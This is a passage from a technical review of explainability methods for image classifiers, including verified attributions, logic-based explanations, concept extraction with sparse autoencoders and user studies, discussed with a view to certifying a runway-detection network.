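Suppose the "runway" output is at least 1.2 and the "taxiway" output at most 3.0 over the whole region. The overlap bound is 3.0 − 1.2 = 1.8, so the analysis can't exclude a wrong answer. With the tarmac held fixed, the limits might be 2.5 and 2.1. The bound falls to −0.4, which proves that no change of this size outside the tarmac can turn the answer into "taxiway". The tarmac's score is the drop in the bound, 2.2. If holding the sky fixed lowers the bound only to 1.7, the sky scores 0.1.

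The proof covers the answer, not the ranking of the cells. Each score is the difference between two upper limits, either of which may be far from the true value, so a score can be too high or too low. In the example of the two copies of *a*, a pixel with no effect on the output could get a positive score, because holding it fixed removes slack from the upper limit. Fel and colleagues prove that EVA gives the highest rank to the pixels involved in the smallest change that alters the answer. However, their proof assumes that there is only one such change and that *ε* equals its size, and it uses the exact overlap instead of the upper limit.

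On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, EVA had the best Deletion, Insertion and MuFidelity scores of nine methods. On CIFAR-10, its MuFidelity was 0.352, compared with 0.157 for RISE, the next best. A version that estimates the overlap from random samples instead of using a proof was 11 to 15 times slower and did worse on Deletion and Insertion, but its MuFidelity on CIFAR-10 was higher than EVA's, at 0.397.

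The quality of the heatmaps also depends on how tight the limits are. The table gives results for the MNIST network.

| How the program finds the limits | Average overlap bound | Deletion (lower is better) | MuFidelity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges | 4.58 | 0.148 | 0.222 |
| Linear formulas, from input to output | 2.66 | 0.150 | 0.209 |
| Linear formulas, from output to input | 2.36 | 0.115 | 0.274 |
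| All three combined | 1.55 | 0.089 | 0.428 |

The true average overlap is the same in every row, so at least 3.03 of the 4.58 in the first row is slack. The network had only five layers, and the combined method was too computationally demanding for larger networks.

For VGG16 on ImageNet, Fel and colleagues used a hybrid version of EVA. They ran the network on random changes to the image, recorded the range of values in the second-to-last layer, and calculated limits only for the rest of the network. Random changes almost never reach the true extremes, so the hybrid loses the formal guarantee, as they acknowledge. For a network of this size, an EVA heatmap is therefore evidence based on sampling, like a RISE heatmap. The hybrid ranked first on Insertion, third on MuFidelity and fifth on Deletion, and took about a minute per heatmap.

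### Sets of features that fix the answer

João Marques-Silva, who worked partly at ANITI and is now at the University of Lleida in Spain, leads a programme that defines explanations in terms of logic. Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, surveys the results. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose present values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features take. In symbols, a set *S* is sufficient for the decision *κ*(*v*) on an input *v* if

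*κ*(*x*) = *κ*(*v*) for every *x* that has the same values as *v* on *S*

The set must also be minimal, so that dropping any one feature breaks the guarantee. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that could change the decision if they took other values while the rest stayed fixed.

A detector could use the function 2*x*₁ + *x*₂*x*₃ to make a decision by accepting an image whenever the total is at least 2. As before, *x*₁ is the tarmac and *x*₂ and *x*₃ are the painted lines, and each is 1 if visible and 0 if not. The total is at least 2 when the tarmac is visible and at most 1 when it isn't, so the tarmac alone is the only abductive explanation and the only contrastive one.

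The Shapley values of the total still give each line 0.5, because the lines raise the total from 2 to 3 even though the decision is already settled. An applicant whose requirement concerns the decision should explain the decision, not the score. Shapley values computed for the accept-or-reject outcome would give both lines zero.

One decision can have several abductive explanations. Suppose a detector accepts any image in which it detects the tarmac or the approach lights, and a particular image shows both. The tarmac is one abductive explanation and the lights are another. An engineer who saw only the first might conclude that the detector doesn't use the lights. The contrastive explanation contains both, since both would have to disappear before the decision changed. In general, every abductive explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive one, and a program can compute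 the complete list of either kind from the complete list of the other.

### Shapley values of a decision

A feature is relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that exact Shapley values can give an irrelevant feature a non-zero score, rank it above a relevant one, or give a relevant feature a score of zero. Because these values are exact, sampling error does not cause the mismatches.

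*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives a counterexample with four yes-or-no features in which the only irrelevant feature gets the largest Shapley value. A simple rule with the same explanations shows how this can happen. A warning sounds if the crew has not muted it and exactly one of three sensors reports a fault. Suppose the warning is unmuted, no sensor reports a fault, and no warning sounds. The mute setting is irrelevant here because the sensor readings alone rule out a warning, and leaving it unmuted does not help prevent one.

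The three quiet sensors guarantee that the warning stays silent, whatever the position of the mute switch, so the switch is irrelevant. A fault in any one of the sensors would set off the warning. However, if all sixteen combinations of inputs are equally likely, the Shapley values are 0.17 for the switch and −0.12 for each sensor. The warning sounds in 3 of the 16 combinations, and in 3 of the 8 in which the switch is off. Learning that the switch is off therefore makes a warning more likely until the state of all three sensors is known. Shapley values average over every order of learning the inputs, so the switch gets its positive value from the orders in which it comes before the last sensor.

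The survey by Marques-Silva includes a more extreme case, a model that returns a number. It returns 0.5 whenever *x*₁ is 1, and otherwise 0, 2.25 or 4.5 depending on *x*₂ and *x*₃. For the input (1, 1, 2), *x*₁ alone fixes the result, but the Shapley values are 0, −0.0625 and −0.25. Fixing *x*₁ lowers the average output in some orders and raises it in others, and the effects cancel. (The survey treats outputs that differ by up to 0.5 as equal. Taken literally, this would make *x*₃ relevant too, so the example needs a smaller tolerance.)

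Defenders of Shapley values can reply that the two approaches measure different things and don't have to agree. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) anticipate this reply in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, arguing that a feature with no bearing on a decision should have no importance. They also prove that, when features have a limited number of possible values, the smallest set of feature changes that alters the decision never includes an irrelevant feature.

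Defenders of Shapley values can also question the assumption that all inputs are equally likely. If crews mute the warning only 1% of the time, the switch's Shapley value falls from 0.17 to 0.003, and the sensors rank first. Abductive explanations have a similar weakness, since they must hold even for combinations of inputs that never occur. Marques-Silva cites work on learning which combinations are realistic and excluding the rest.

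*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of inputs, there are yes-or-no functions in which Shapley values rank irrelevant features above relevant ones, but it leaves open how common such functions are. Shapley values may still be useful for finding faults, but these counterexamples mean that an applicant can't cite a low score as proof that a decision doesn't depend on a feature. The impossibility theorem for additive scores implies the same limit.

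### Restricting the proof to nearby images

Programs can find abductive explanations quickly for decision trees and some other simple models, but neural networks have been a problem since the first attempts in 2019. Much recent work therefore proves a weaker claim, in which the other pixels may change only by up to *ε*. Each step is then a question that existing verification programs can answer:

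1. Hold every pixel fixed.
2. Free one pixel, and ask the verifier whether any change within *ε* to the freed pixels can alter the answer.
3. If none can, leave the pixel free. Otherwise, fix it again.
4. Repeat for every pixel. The pixels that remain fixed are the explanation.

The program can't test each pixel separately and then free every one that passes, because, like occlusion, this would miss pixels that can substitute for each other.

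*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) comes from researchers at Airbus, IRT Saint Exupéry and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, including Melanie Ducoffe, who also worked on EVA. It uses linear limits to calculate the most that each pixel could reduce the predicted class's lead over each rival, which avoids testing the pixels one by one. Suppose "runway" leads "taxiway" by 10 and "road" by 20. Pixel A could reduce these leads by up to 2 and 8, pixel B by 7 and 4, and pixel C by 3 and 3. Freeing A and C together reduces the leads by at most 5 and 11, so "runway" still wins. Adding B would raise the first total to 12, more than the lead of 10, so B stays fixed. The program then recalculates the limits for a smaller region, which makes them tighter, and looks for more pixels to free.

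*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) presents FaVeX, a method that saves time by reusing parts of earlier proofs. FaVeX sorts pixels into three groups: those the verifier has cleared, those where it found a change that alters the answer, and those where it ran out of time. Earlier methods combined the last two groups, so a reader couldn't tell whether a pixel was necessary or the verifier hadn't finished checking it.

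The table includes the largest networks in the two papers, with an older exact method, VERIX+, for comparison. The times come from different machines.

| Method | Network and images | *ε* (full brightness = 1) | Features left in the explanation | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERIX+ | Small convolutional network, road signs | 0.01 | 338 | 185 seconds |
| FAME | The same network | 0.01 | 322 | 7.4 seconds |
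| FAME | ResNet-2B, CIFAR-10 | 0.008 | 548 | 32 minutes |
| FaVeX | CNN-7, MNIST | 0.25 | 457 | 74 minutes |
| FaVeX | CNN-7, CIFAR-10 | 0.063 | 733 | 109 minutes |

CNN-7 has 230,000 activations (units that can switch on or off) and 17 million parameters, so proofs are now possible for networks of a useful size. But its designers trained it to make such proofs easier, and the FaVeX figures are averages over only three images. All the images in the table are at most 32 × 32 pixels, and a 224 × 224 image has 49 times as many pixels to test as a 32 × 32 one.

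The explanations are also large. On MNIST, FaVeX left 457 of the 784 pixels in the explanation. For 207 of them, it found a change that altered the model's answer. For the other 249 or so, it could not determine whether such a change exists. On ResNet-2B, a single round of FAME removed only 5 or 6 of the 1,024 pixels from the explanation because the limits were so loose, while repeated rounds removed 476. Boumazouza and colleagues also report that the complete procedure removed an average of 241, although its extra steps should only remove more pixels. They attribute most of the excess size to loose limits, so many of the remaining pixels may not matter.

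Restricting the proof to a small neighbourhood changes what the explanation means. If no change within *ε* can alter the answer, the program can free every pixel and the explanation is empty. A very robust runway detector would have empty explanations for most images, and an engineer could not tell from them whether the detector relied on the tarmac or the lights.

### What a certifier could check

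A successful proof shows a certifier that the detector will still answer "runway" if the pixels in the explanation keep their values and no other pixel changes by more than *ε*. This claim doesn't depend on a baseline or a fidelity metric, and a reviewer can check it with a different verifier. Boumazouza and colleagues assume the verifier guarantees fidelity and compare explanations only by size. They also criticise hybrid methods such as EVA for often losing the mathematical properties of a formal explanation.

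A mistake in the verification software could still make the claim false. Researchers in automated reasoning deal with this by having programs produce certificates that a separate program can check. Marques-Silva cites one early attempt to do the same for explanations, but it covers only monotonic classifiers, where raising an input never lowers the output. Researchers can also use exact reasoning to test heuristic explainers. According to the survey, studies since 2019 have found unsound results from LIME, SHAP and Anchors, which looks for sets of features that appear to determine the answer.

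The choice of *ε* determines whether the claim is relevant to a requirement. The ResNet-2B proofs allow each pixel to change by less than 1% of full brightness, whereas a lamp going out could change its pixels by nearly the whole range. To test for dependence on approach lights, an engineer could instead let only the lamps' pixels vary, from black to full brightness. A successful proof would show that the answer for that image doesn't depend on the lamps' brightness. This should also be easier to prove than a claim about the whole image, because the lamps cover few pixels.

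Even then, the proof covers only one image. Marques-Silva reports that verifiers can decide whether a network is robust near a chosen input but not over all possible inputs, so an applicant can prove such claims only for a finite list of test images. At 32 minutes per image, one graphics card would need about a year to process the 17,000 synthetic images in LARD, even if they were as small as those in CIFAR-10. Two photographs of the same approach taken a second apart would usually differ by far more than *ε*, so nearly all of the ODD would lie outside the regions the proofs cover.

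## Concept-based explanations and how they are tested

Concept-based explanations try to identify the feature a network responded to as well as its position. Heatmaps and formal explanations both mark pixels. If either marked the near end of a runway, an engineer would still have to guess whether the network responded to the painted threshold, the edges of the tarmac or the last approach lights, which lie close together there.

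*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". The heatmap doesn't explain the mistake. The CRAFT method traced it mainly to two features the network associates with shovels: dirt, and the ski trousers people often wear to clear snow. This explanation is more informative than the heatmap, but it could still be wrong, so concept methods need their own tests.

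### Testing a concept that the engineer names

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, let the engineer choose the concept. Their method is called TCAV, for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors. To find out whether a runway detector responds to approach lights, an engineer would:

1. Collect pictures of approach lights and a set of random pictures.
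2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations, the numbers that one chosen layer passes on.
3. Train a simple linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to its boundary is the concept activation vector, *v*.
4. Calculate, for each runway image, how fast the runway output rises as the activations move in that direction.
5. Report the share of runway images for which it rises.

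If *f*(*x*) is the layer's activations for image *x*, and *h* is the rest of the network, steps 4 and 5 are

*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*

TCAV score = (number of runway images with *S*(*x*) > 0) / (number of runway images)

Suppose the layer has two units and *v* is (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient of the output for an image is (2, −1), *S* is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so the image counts towards the score. If the gradient is (0.5, −1), *S* is −0.5 and the image doesn't count.

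The score depends only on the sign of *S*, so a concept that raises every image's output by a negligible amount gets the maximum score of 1. Kim and colleagues note that a different measure could also use the size of *S*. The method also relies on gradients, which can be close to zero when the detector is already confident.

Training on any two sets of pictures produces a vector, even if both sets are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and discard the concept unless its scores differ significantly from 0.5. This check removed a misleading result in which dots had seemed important for recognising zebras.

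A concept that passes has a reproducible direction, but the direction may not represent what the engineer intended. If most of the pictures of approach lights were taken at dusk, *v* may partly represent darkness. Kim and colleagues also describe relative vectors, which separate one concept from another instead of from random pictures. An engineer could use one set of dusk approaches with the lights on and another with them off, so that the lights are the main difference.

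Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on networks whose behaviour they could partly check. They wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks with different proportions of wrong captions. Each network's accuracy on photographs without captions showed roughly how much it relied on the picture. The TCAV scores for cabs and cucumbers closely followed this accuracy. Fifty people also looked at heatmaps from two of the networks, and correctly identified whether the picture or the caption was more important 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

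TCAV suits certification in one respect, because an engineer can take the concept from a requirement and specify the test in advance. But it can't reveal a cue that nobody has thought of.

### How CRAFT extracts concepts

CRAFT looks for the concepts itself. For the runway detector, it would work like this:

1. Take the images that the network classifies as runways, including those it gets wrong, because the aim is to explain the network and not the labels.
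2. Cut random crops from them and enlarge each crop to the network's input size.
3. Run the crops through part of the network and store the activations in a table *A*, with one row per crop.
4. Split *A* into two smaller tables, *U* and *W*. Each column of *W* is a concept, and *U* records how much of each concept each crop contains.
5. If a concept looks like a mixture, take the tenth of the crops in which it is strongest and repeat step 4 at an earlier layer.
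6. Rank the concepts by their Sobol indices, which here come from randomly reducing the concepts' amounts instead of dimming regions of the image.
7. Calculate how each concept's amount depends on the pixels, and draw a separate heatmap for each concept.

An earlier method, ACE, cut out irregularly shaped segments and filled the space around them with a baseline colour. CRAFT uses rectangular crops, which need no filling and resemble the crops usually included in modern networks' training.

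Step 4 is non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which minimises

½ ‖*A* − *UW*ᵀ‖², with no negative numbers in *U* or *W*

Each crop is then a sum of concepts, and no concept can cancel another. Step 5 is useful because the last layers of a classifier pull images of the same class together, which can blend features that were separate earlier. Step 7 is difficult because *U* comes from an optimisation rather than a formula. Fel and colleagues obtain the derivatives from the conditions that any optimal solution must satisfy.

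NMF can have more than one solution. Suppose one unit responds to edge lines and another to lamps, and three crops have activations of (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3). The concepts (1, 0) for edge lines and (0, 1) for lamps reproduce all three activations exactly. So do the mixed concepts (3, 1) and (1, 3), in amounts of (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). If the rest of the network uses only the edge-line unit, the first pair correctly gives the lamps no importance. With the second pair, both concepts affect the output, and an engineer might conclude that the detector uses the lamps.

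Fel and colleagues acknowledge that solutions may not be unique. They found little variation between runs in their experiments but have no formal guarantee.

A person, not the method, names each concept by looking at the crops in which it is strongest and deciding what they have in common. Fel and colleagues concede that some concepts are hard to name and that naming them can introduce confirmation bias. For example, an engineer who expects to find "runway edge" may give that name to a concept that also responds to roads.

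They tested the concepts in several ways:

- **Coherence.** People saw five crops, one of which came from a different concept, and had to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. For the original concepts, 36 machine-learning experts were right 70% of the time and 37 other people 61%. For the narrower concepts from step 5, the figures were 75% and 67%, but the experts' improvement was not statistically significant.
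- **Importance.** They removed concepts from the activations in order of importance and recorded how fast the output fell. On 100,000 images, it fell faster with the Sobol ranking than with the TCAV ranking.
- **Random weights.** When they scrambled the network's weights, the concepts changed drastically and mostly reflected colour.

The results suggest that the concepts depend on what the network has learned and that people can often recognise them, but they don't show that people name the concepts correctly.

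### Dictionary learning followed by attribution

The Toulouse group's later paper, *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023), showed that CRAFT and its main rivals share a structure. It describes concept extraction as dictionary learning, which approximates a large set of data by combining entries from a smaller "dictionary", and concept ranking as ordinary attribution with concepts in place of pixels. TCAV ranks concepts using the gradient, and CRAFT uses Sobol indices.

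All the extraction methods minimise the same error, ‖*A* − *UV*ᵀ‖², where *V* is the dictionary, but under different constraints. K-means, which ACE uses, assigns each crop to a single concept. Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the concepts to be at right angles, and NMF allows no negative numbers. The table gives results for the last layer of ResNet50, averaged over ten ImageNet classes with 16,000 images each.

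| Method | Reconstruction error (lower is better) | Sparsity: share of amounts that are zero | Change between subsets of the data (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |

(The paper defines sparsity as the share of amounts that are *not* zero, but K-means gives each crop only one concept, so its 0.95 must be the share of zeros.)

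Sparse explanations are easier to read because each image involves few concepts. Fel and colleagues prefer NMF as a compromise, since PCA's concepts change too much and K-means can't describe an image that contains several features. But all three methods have large reconstruction errors. The explanation omits any part of the activations that the dictionary leaves out, which could include a dependence on approach lights.

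Concept-based explanations also share attribution's problems. Removing a concept by setting its amount to zero is a choice of baseline, and the resulting activations may be unlike those of any real image. Sobol indices still have no sign, so they don't show whether a concept raises or lowers the model's output.

The group also adapted Deletion, Insertion and MuFidelity to remove or restore concepts instead of pixels. On ResNet50, concepts from later layers scored better on all three metrics.

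Fel and colleagues prove that Integrated Gradients, occlusion, RISE and gradient × input always rank concepts in the best possible order in the last layer before the output. The output is a weighted sum of that layer's activations, so each concept separately contributes its amount times a fixed weight. Suppose the contributions to a runway score are 3 for "runway edge", 0.5 for "tarmac texture" and −0.6 for "grass", for a total of 2.9. Deleting the concepts in that order takes the output from 2.9 to −0.1, then −0.6, then 0, and no other order gives a smaller area under the curve.

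Sobol indices, which CRAFT uses to rank concepts, are not on that list. They depend on the squares of the contributions, here 9, 0.25 and 0.36, so they rank grass above tarmac texture. Deleting grass second raises the output to 0.5 and increases the average area from 0.25 to 0.62. CRAFT's ranking is therefore not always the best for concepts from this layer.

The proof covers only the network's final sum, which was already easy to understand. It doesn't show how the earlier layers arrived at "runway edge" or whether they used the approach lights.

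Scoring concepts for each image can also reveal groups of images on which the network is less accurate, which may be more useful to an applicant than the ranking. Fel and colleagues group images by their most important concept and measure the network's accuracy in each group. For the class "lemon", the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of the images. When the most important concept was a pile of round, yellow objects, the network was right only 40% of the time. An engineer who found a similarly weak group among runway images could collect more images like them and test the detector on them, without assuming that the concept's name was right.

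### Sparse autoencoders and concepts that change between runs

Since 2023, researchers have increasingly extracted concepts with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a dictionary of concepts from another network's activations. The common TopK version multiplies the activations by a table of weights, keeps the *K* largest results as the amounts of the corresponding concepts, and rebuilds the activations from those concepts. Sparse autoencoders can learn thousands of concepts from hundreds of millions of activations, which is impractical with most older methods.

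In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found that these dictionaries are unstable. They trained autoencoders four times on the same activations, changing only the random seed, then matched the concepts from different runs as well as possible and averaged the cosine similarity of the pairs. Identical dictionaries would score 1. The table gives results for dictionaries of 2,000 concepts from DINOv2, a large vision transformer.

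| Method | Variation in the activations that the concepts reproduce | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|
| TopK sparse autoencoder | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.93 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.93 |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 89.3% | 0.93 |

The vision network, unlike retrained detectors, was the same in every run, so the differences must come from the method. A concept that an applicant cites from one run might have no close match in the next.

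Fel and colleagues proposed the archetypal autoencoder in the last row as a solution. Each of its concepts has to be a weighted average of real activations, or close to one, so it can't point in a direction that the data never take. In practice, the averages use 32,000 typical activations selected with K-means.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, argue that the high agreement comes from the experimental set-up. Every archetypal run started with the same K-means dictionary, so the runs agreed perfectly before training began. When they gave each run a random start, on activations from a small language model, the archetypal dictionaries ended about twice as far apart as ordinary TopK ones (0.35 versus 0.17). An edge detector gets a perfect MeGe score for a similar reason.

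They also found a flaw in the measurement. If all the activations lie far from zero in roughly the same direction, any two concepts near them look similar. On DINOv2, the average similarity between the K-means centres was 0.30, and it fell to zero after they subtracted the mean.

This undermines the claim about stability, but not necessarily the other evidence for archetypal autoencoders. Fel and colleagues also made collages of four objects and checked whether single concepts could identify each object. On DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal version was right 94% of the time, compared with 81% for TopK. Brzozowski and Chung leave open whether the method has such benefits.

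Later in 2026, Choi, Lim and colleagues offered a different explanation for the instability in *Beyond SAEs*. An autoencoder estimates the amounts in a single step, and errors in these estimates distort the dictionary during training. Their method, ConSDL, optimises the amounts separately for each activation. Across two vision and two language networks, it improved agreement between dictionaries by 17.6% and between amounts by 35.9%, compared with the average of six kinds of autoencoder.

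They also tested the methods on artificial activations with a known dictionary. TopK recovered a dictionary of about 3,000 concepts almost perfectly, with a similarity of 0.98, but its similarity was only 0.18 for a dictionary of about 12,000 concepts. ConSDL recovered the dictionary almost perfectly in all 16 settings. Methods that agreed better between runs also tended to recover the true dictionary better, with a correlation of 0.90. Agreement between runs is therefore useful evidence about a dictionary if the runs start from different points. However, real activations may not have the simple structure of the artificial ones.

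Feature stability also depends on the autoencoder's settings. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable when each activation could use 64 of them, 56% when it could use 128, and almost none when it could use 256. Statistics from a single run predicted fairly well which features would be stable, so an engineer might be able to exclude concepts that are likely to be unstable without training many autoencoders.

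An unstable concept can still be meaningful. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that stable features carry most of the information that matters for a model's predictions. Unstable features have little effect individually, but groups of them can span the same set of directions in every run, even though the individual features differ. The edge-line and lamp example is ambiguous in the same way. An applicant might therefore be able to make a reliable claim about a group of concepts even when the individual concepts change.

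*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) says that getting the same result from run to run is a "bare minimum" for high-stakes uses. Certification would surely be one of them.

### Concepts in a runway network

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, Stanford University, 2026) applies these ideas to a network that locates the four corners of a runway, from which another program can calculate the aircraft's position. The study uses LARDv2, the successor to the Toulouse group's runway dataset.

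They argue that testing alone can't distinguish a network that has learned the task from one that relies on accidental cues. As a minimum condition for assurance, they propose that the network should represent the structure of the runway separately from the style of the picture, and that its answers should depend mostly on the structure. They present this as evidence towards EASA's objectives on a system's "situation representation", which they take to include a network's internal features.

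The network is a small version of DINOv2. It divides a 224 × 224 image into 256 patches and describes each patch *p* with a list of 384 numbers, *z*ₚ. A simple output stage, or head, then locates each corner:

corner position = Σ *α*ₚ*c*ₚ, with *α*ₚ = softmax(*w* · *z*ₚ)

*c*ₚ is the centre of the patch, *w* is a list of learned weights for that corner, and softmax turns the patch scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head has about 1,500 weights. Valentin and colleagues kept it small so that the patch descriptions would have to contain nearly all the information needed for the prediction, which makes them the right place to look for concepts.

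The median error on test images was 1.9 pixels and the mean was 4.4. Valentin and colleagues consider the median typically acceptable, but they also write that errors above two pixels can shift the calculated position by hundreds of metres. Nearly half the images must have errors of around two pixels or more. The task was also made easier by cropping every image to contain the whole runway and adding a coloured square in the corner that indicated which of several parallel runways to find.

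#### Separating content from style

Valentin and colleagues used K-SVD, an older dictionary-learning method, to extract a dictionary of 512 concepts, which they call atoms. Each patch description combines at most eight atoms. The dictionary reproduced more than 90% of the variation in a held-out sample, but that sample came from the patches the head weights most heavily and a summary of each image, so the figure may not apply to the rest of the image. They also built the dictionary from the test images, and a certifier might ask them to repeat the analysis on new ones.

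LARDv2 contains images from four sources: a flight simulator, Google Earth Studio, and satellite pictures from ArcGIS and Bing Maps. The same kind of scene looks different in each, so Valentin and colleagues measured how often each atom was active in each source and calculated

variation = standard deviation of the four rates / mean of the four rates

An atom that is active in 10%, 11%, 9% and 10% of the patches from four sources has a variation below 0.1. One that is active in 30%, 2%, 1% and 3% has a variation above 1 and probably responds to something specific to the first source. The half of the atoms with the lowest variation was classed as content and the other half as style.

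Valentin and colleagues then displayed the patches in which selected atoms were strongest. The content atoms responded to threshold markings, tarmac edges and horizon lines, and the style atoms to textures and rendering artefacts. They describe the selection as "slightly curated", so it illustrates the split between content and style atoms but is weak evidence that the split is right for all 512 atoms.

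The criterion's main weakness is that it measures whether a feature is common to the sources, not whether the feature should matter. If approach lights appear about equally often in all four sources, an atom that responds to them counts as content, even if the network has to work without them. Valentin and colleagues similarly note that if all four sources had clear skies, atoms that respond to them would be misclassified.

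#### How much the head relies on content

To measure the head's reliance on an atom *d*, Valentin and colleagues multiply the size of the head's response to it by the atom's average strength:

reliance = ‖*Wd*‖ × average of |amount of *d*|

where *W* contains the head's weights for all four corners. Content atoms received 82% of the total reliance and style atoms 18%, averaged over five runs with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points.

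To interpret this figure of about 80%, an engineer could calculate the same share without the head's weights. If that share were also about 80%, the head would have shown no preference for content. Half the atoms are content by definition, but a 50% baseline may be misleading because content atoms could be active more often or more strongly than the others.

The measure can also include atoms that don't affect the answer. Softmax depends only on differences between the patches' scores, so an atom that adds the same amount to every patch's score changes nothing, even if its reliance score is large. Removing each atom and measuring how far the corners move would avoid this problem, and Valentin and colleagues name such tests as future work.

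They also trained the same network from scratch, without DINOv2's earlier training. Its median error was much higher, at 3.2 pixels, but its reliance on content was almost the same, at 80%. High reliance on content may be necessary for a good network, as they propose, but they acknowledge that the measure can't explain the difference in accuracy between these two networks.

#### A monitor that checks for atoms

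The other part of the study is a monitor for use in flight. It would reject the network's answer for an image if it found too few of the internal features the network normally relies on. Valentin and colleagues call such an image "out of model scope". The image could come from within the ODD and produce a normal-looking answer, so monitors on the inputs and outputs might both miss it.

The monitor summarises the patches that the head weights most heavily, finds the atoms in the summary, and calculates

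probability that the image is in scope = *σ*(*b* + Σ *β*ⱼ*a*ⱼ)

where *a*ⱼ is 1 if atom *j* is present and 0 if not, and *σ* converts any number to a probability. The constant *b* can't be positive and the weights *β*ⱼ can't be negative, so the monitor starts from rejection and each atom can only count in the image's favour. With *b* = −3 and a weight of 2 per atom, one atom gives a probability of 27% and three give 95%. Training also penalises the total weight, which reduces most of the weights to zero.

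At one illustrative setting, the monitor used 34 of the 512 atoms, and 78% of these were content. Its AUROC was 0.96, meaning a random in-scope image scored higher than a random out-of-scope image 96% of the time. This is a good result for such a simple monitor. When it rejects an image, an engineer can see which atoms were missing.

But the test dataset was artificial, because its out-of-scope images were crops of the same pictures with all four runway corners outside the frame. The result shows that the monitor can usually detect when the runway is missing, which is easier than detecting when the network has misinterpreted a visible runway. AUROC also doesn't measure the share of bad images the monitor would accept at a particular threshold, which a safety assessment would need.

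#### What the study still lacks

Valentin and colleagues tested one task and one kind of network, and they list three further steps towards evidence that is ready for certification:

- **A specification of which atoms should count as content.** At present, the data decide this. An applicant would have to state in advance that, for example, threshold markings should matter and approach lights should not, which would also give each atom a requirement to trace to.
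- **An analysis of the dictionary's coverage.** An applicant would need to know whether the atoms capture everything in the patch descriptions that affects the answer, including in rare conditions.
- **Stability across training seeds.** The content share was similar in all five runs, but the runs could have reached similar totals with different atoms. Engineers would have to match the atoms between runs, as researchers do for sparse autoencoders, and start each dictionary from a different point.

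## Whether explanations help the people who use them

An engineer can have a faithful explanation of a runway detector and still be unable to predict its output on the next image. Simulatability measures an explanation's usefulness by how well it helps a person predict the model's outputs on new inputs. For example, an engineer might study heatmaps for fifteen approaches, then predict which new photographs, shown without heatmaps, the detector will classify as runways. If the engineer has learned from the heatmaps that the detector relies on approach lights, they should predict a miss whenever the lights are off.

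The researchers can run the network on each image and see what it does, so this test, unlike a fidelity test, has a known right answer for every image.

### Predicting what a network will do

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran the test with 1,150 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. There were three tasks:

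- Huskies and wolves: the network judged by the background instead of the animal. Participants had to discover this bias.
- Leaves: the network distinguished two plant families that people can't tell apart by the shape of the leaf. Participants had to find out which details it used.
- Foxes: ResNet50, trained on ImageNet, often confused kit foxes with red foxes. Participants had to understand its mistakes.

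Each person saw five images with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. They did this three times. Most groups saw a heatmap with each of the five examples, but nobody saw heatmaps during the predictions, because a heatmap might give away the answer. Participants could look back at the examples, so the test didn't depend on memory.

One control group saw no heatmaps. Another saw maps of the visually conspicuous parts of each image, computed without the network, to control for the possibility that any extra picture made people pay more attention. The network misclassified half of the husky and fox images, so anyone who simply named the animal would score 50%. Colin and colleagues excluded people who failed comprehension or attention checks, leaving 723 participants, about 30 for each method in each task.

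The score after *K* examples is

Utility-*K* = accuracy with explanations / accuracy without explanations

and the overall utility combines the three rounds. For the huskies, people who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps predicted the network's answer 82% of the time on average, compared with 62% for people who saw none, which gives a utility of 1.34. The asterisks in the table mark methods that were significantly better than no heatmap.

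| What participants saw | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map made without the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient (saliency) | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Heatmaps clearly helped people find the simple bias in the husky task, helped less with the leaves, and didn't help at all with the foxes. The best method also depended on the task. Grad-CAM ranked first for the huskies and last for the foxes, while the plain gradient tied for last for the huskies and tied for first for the leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that gradient heatmaps break up a large area such as snow into scattered specks, which matters less when the network uses fine details such as leaf veins. SmoothGrad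 was the only method with a significant benefit in two tasks.

They also conclude from the control maps that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The evidence for this is weaker, since on the leaves the control group did slightly better than the group without heatmaps.

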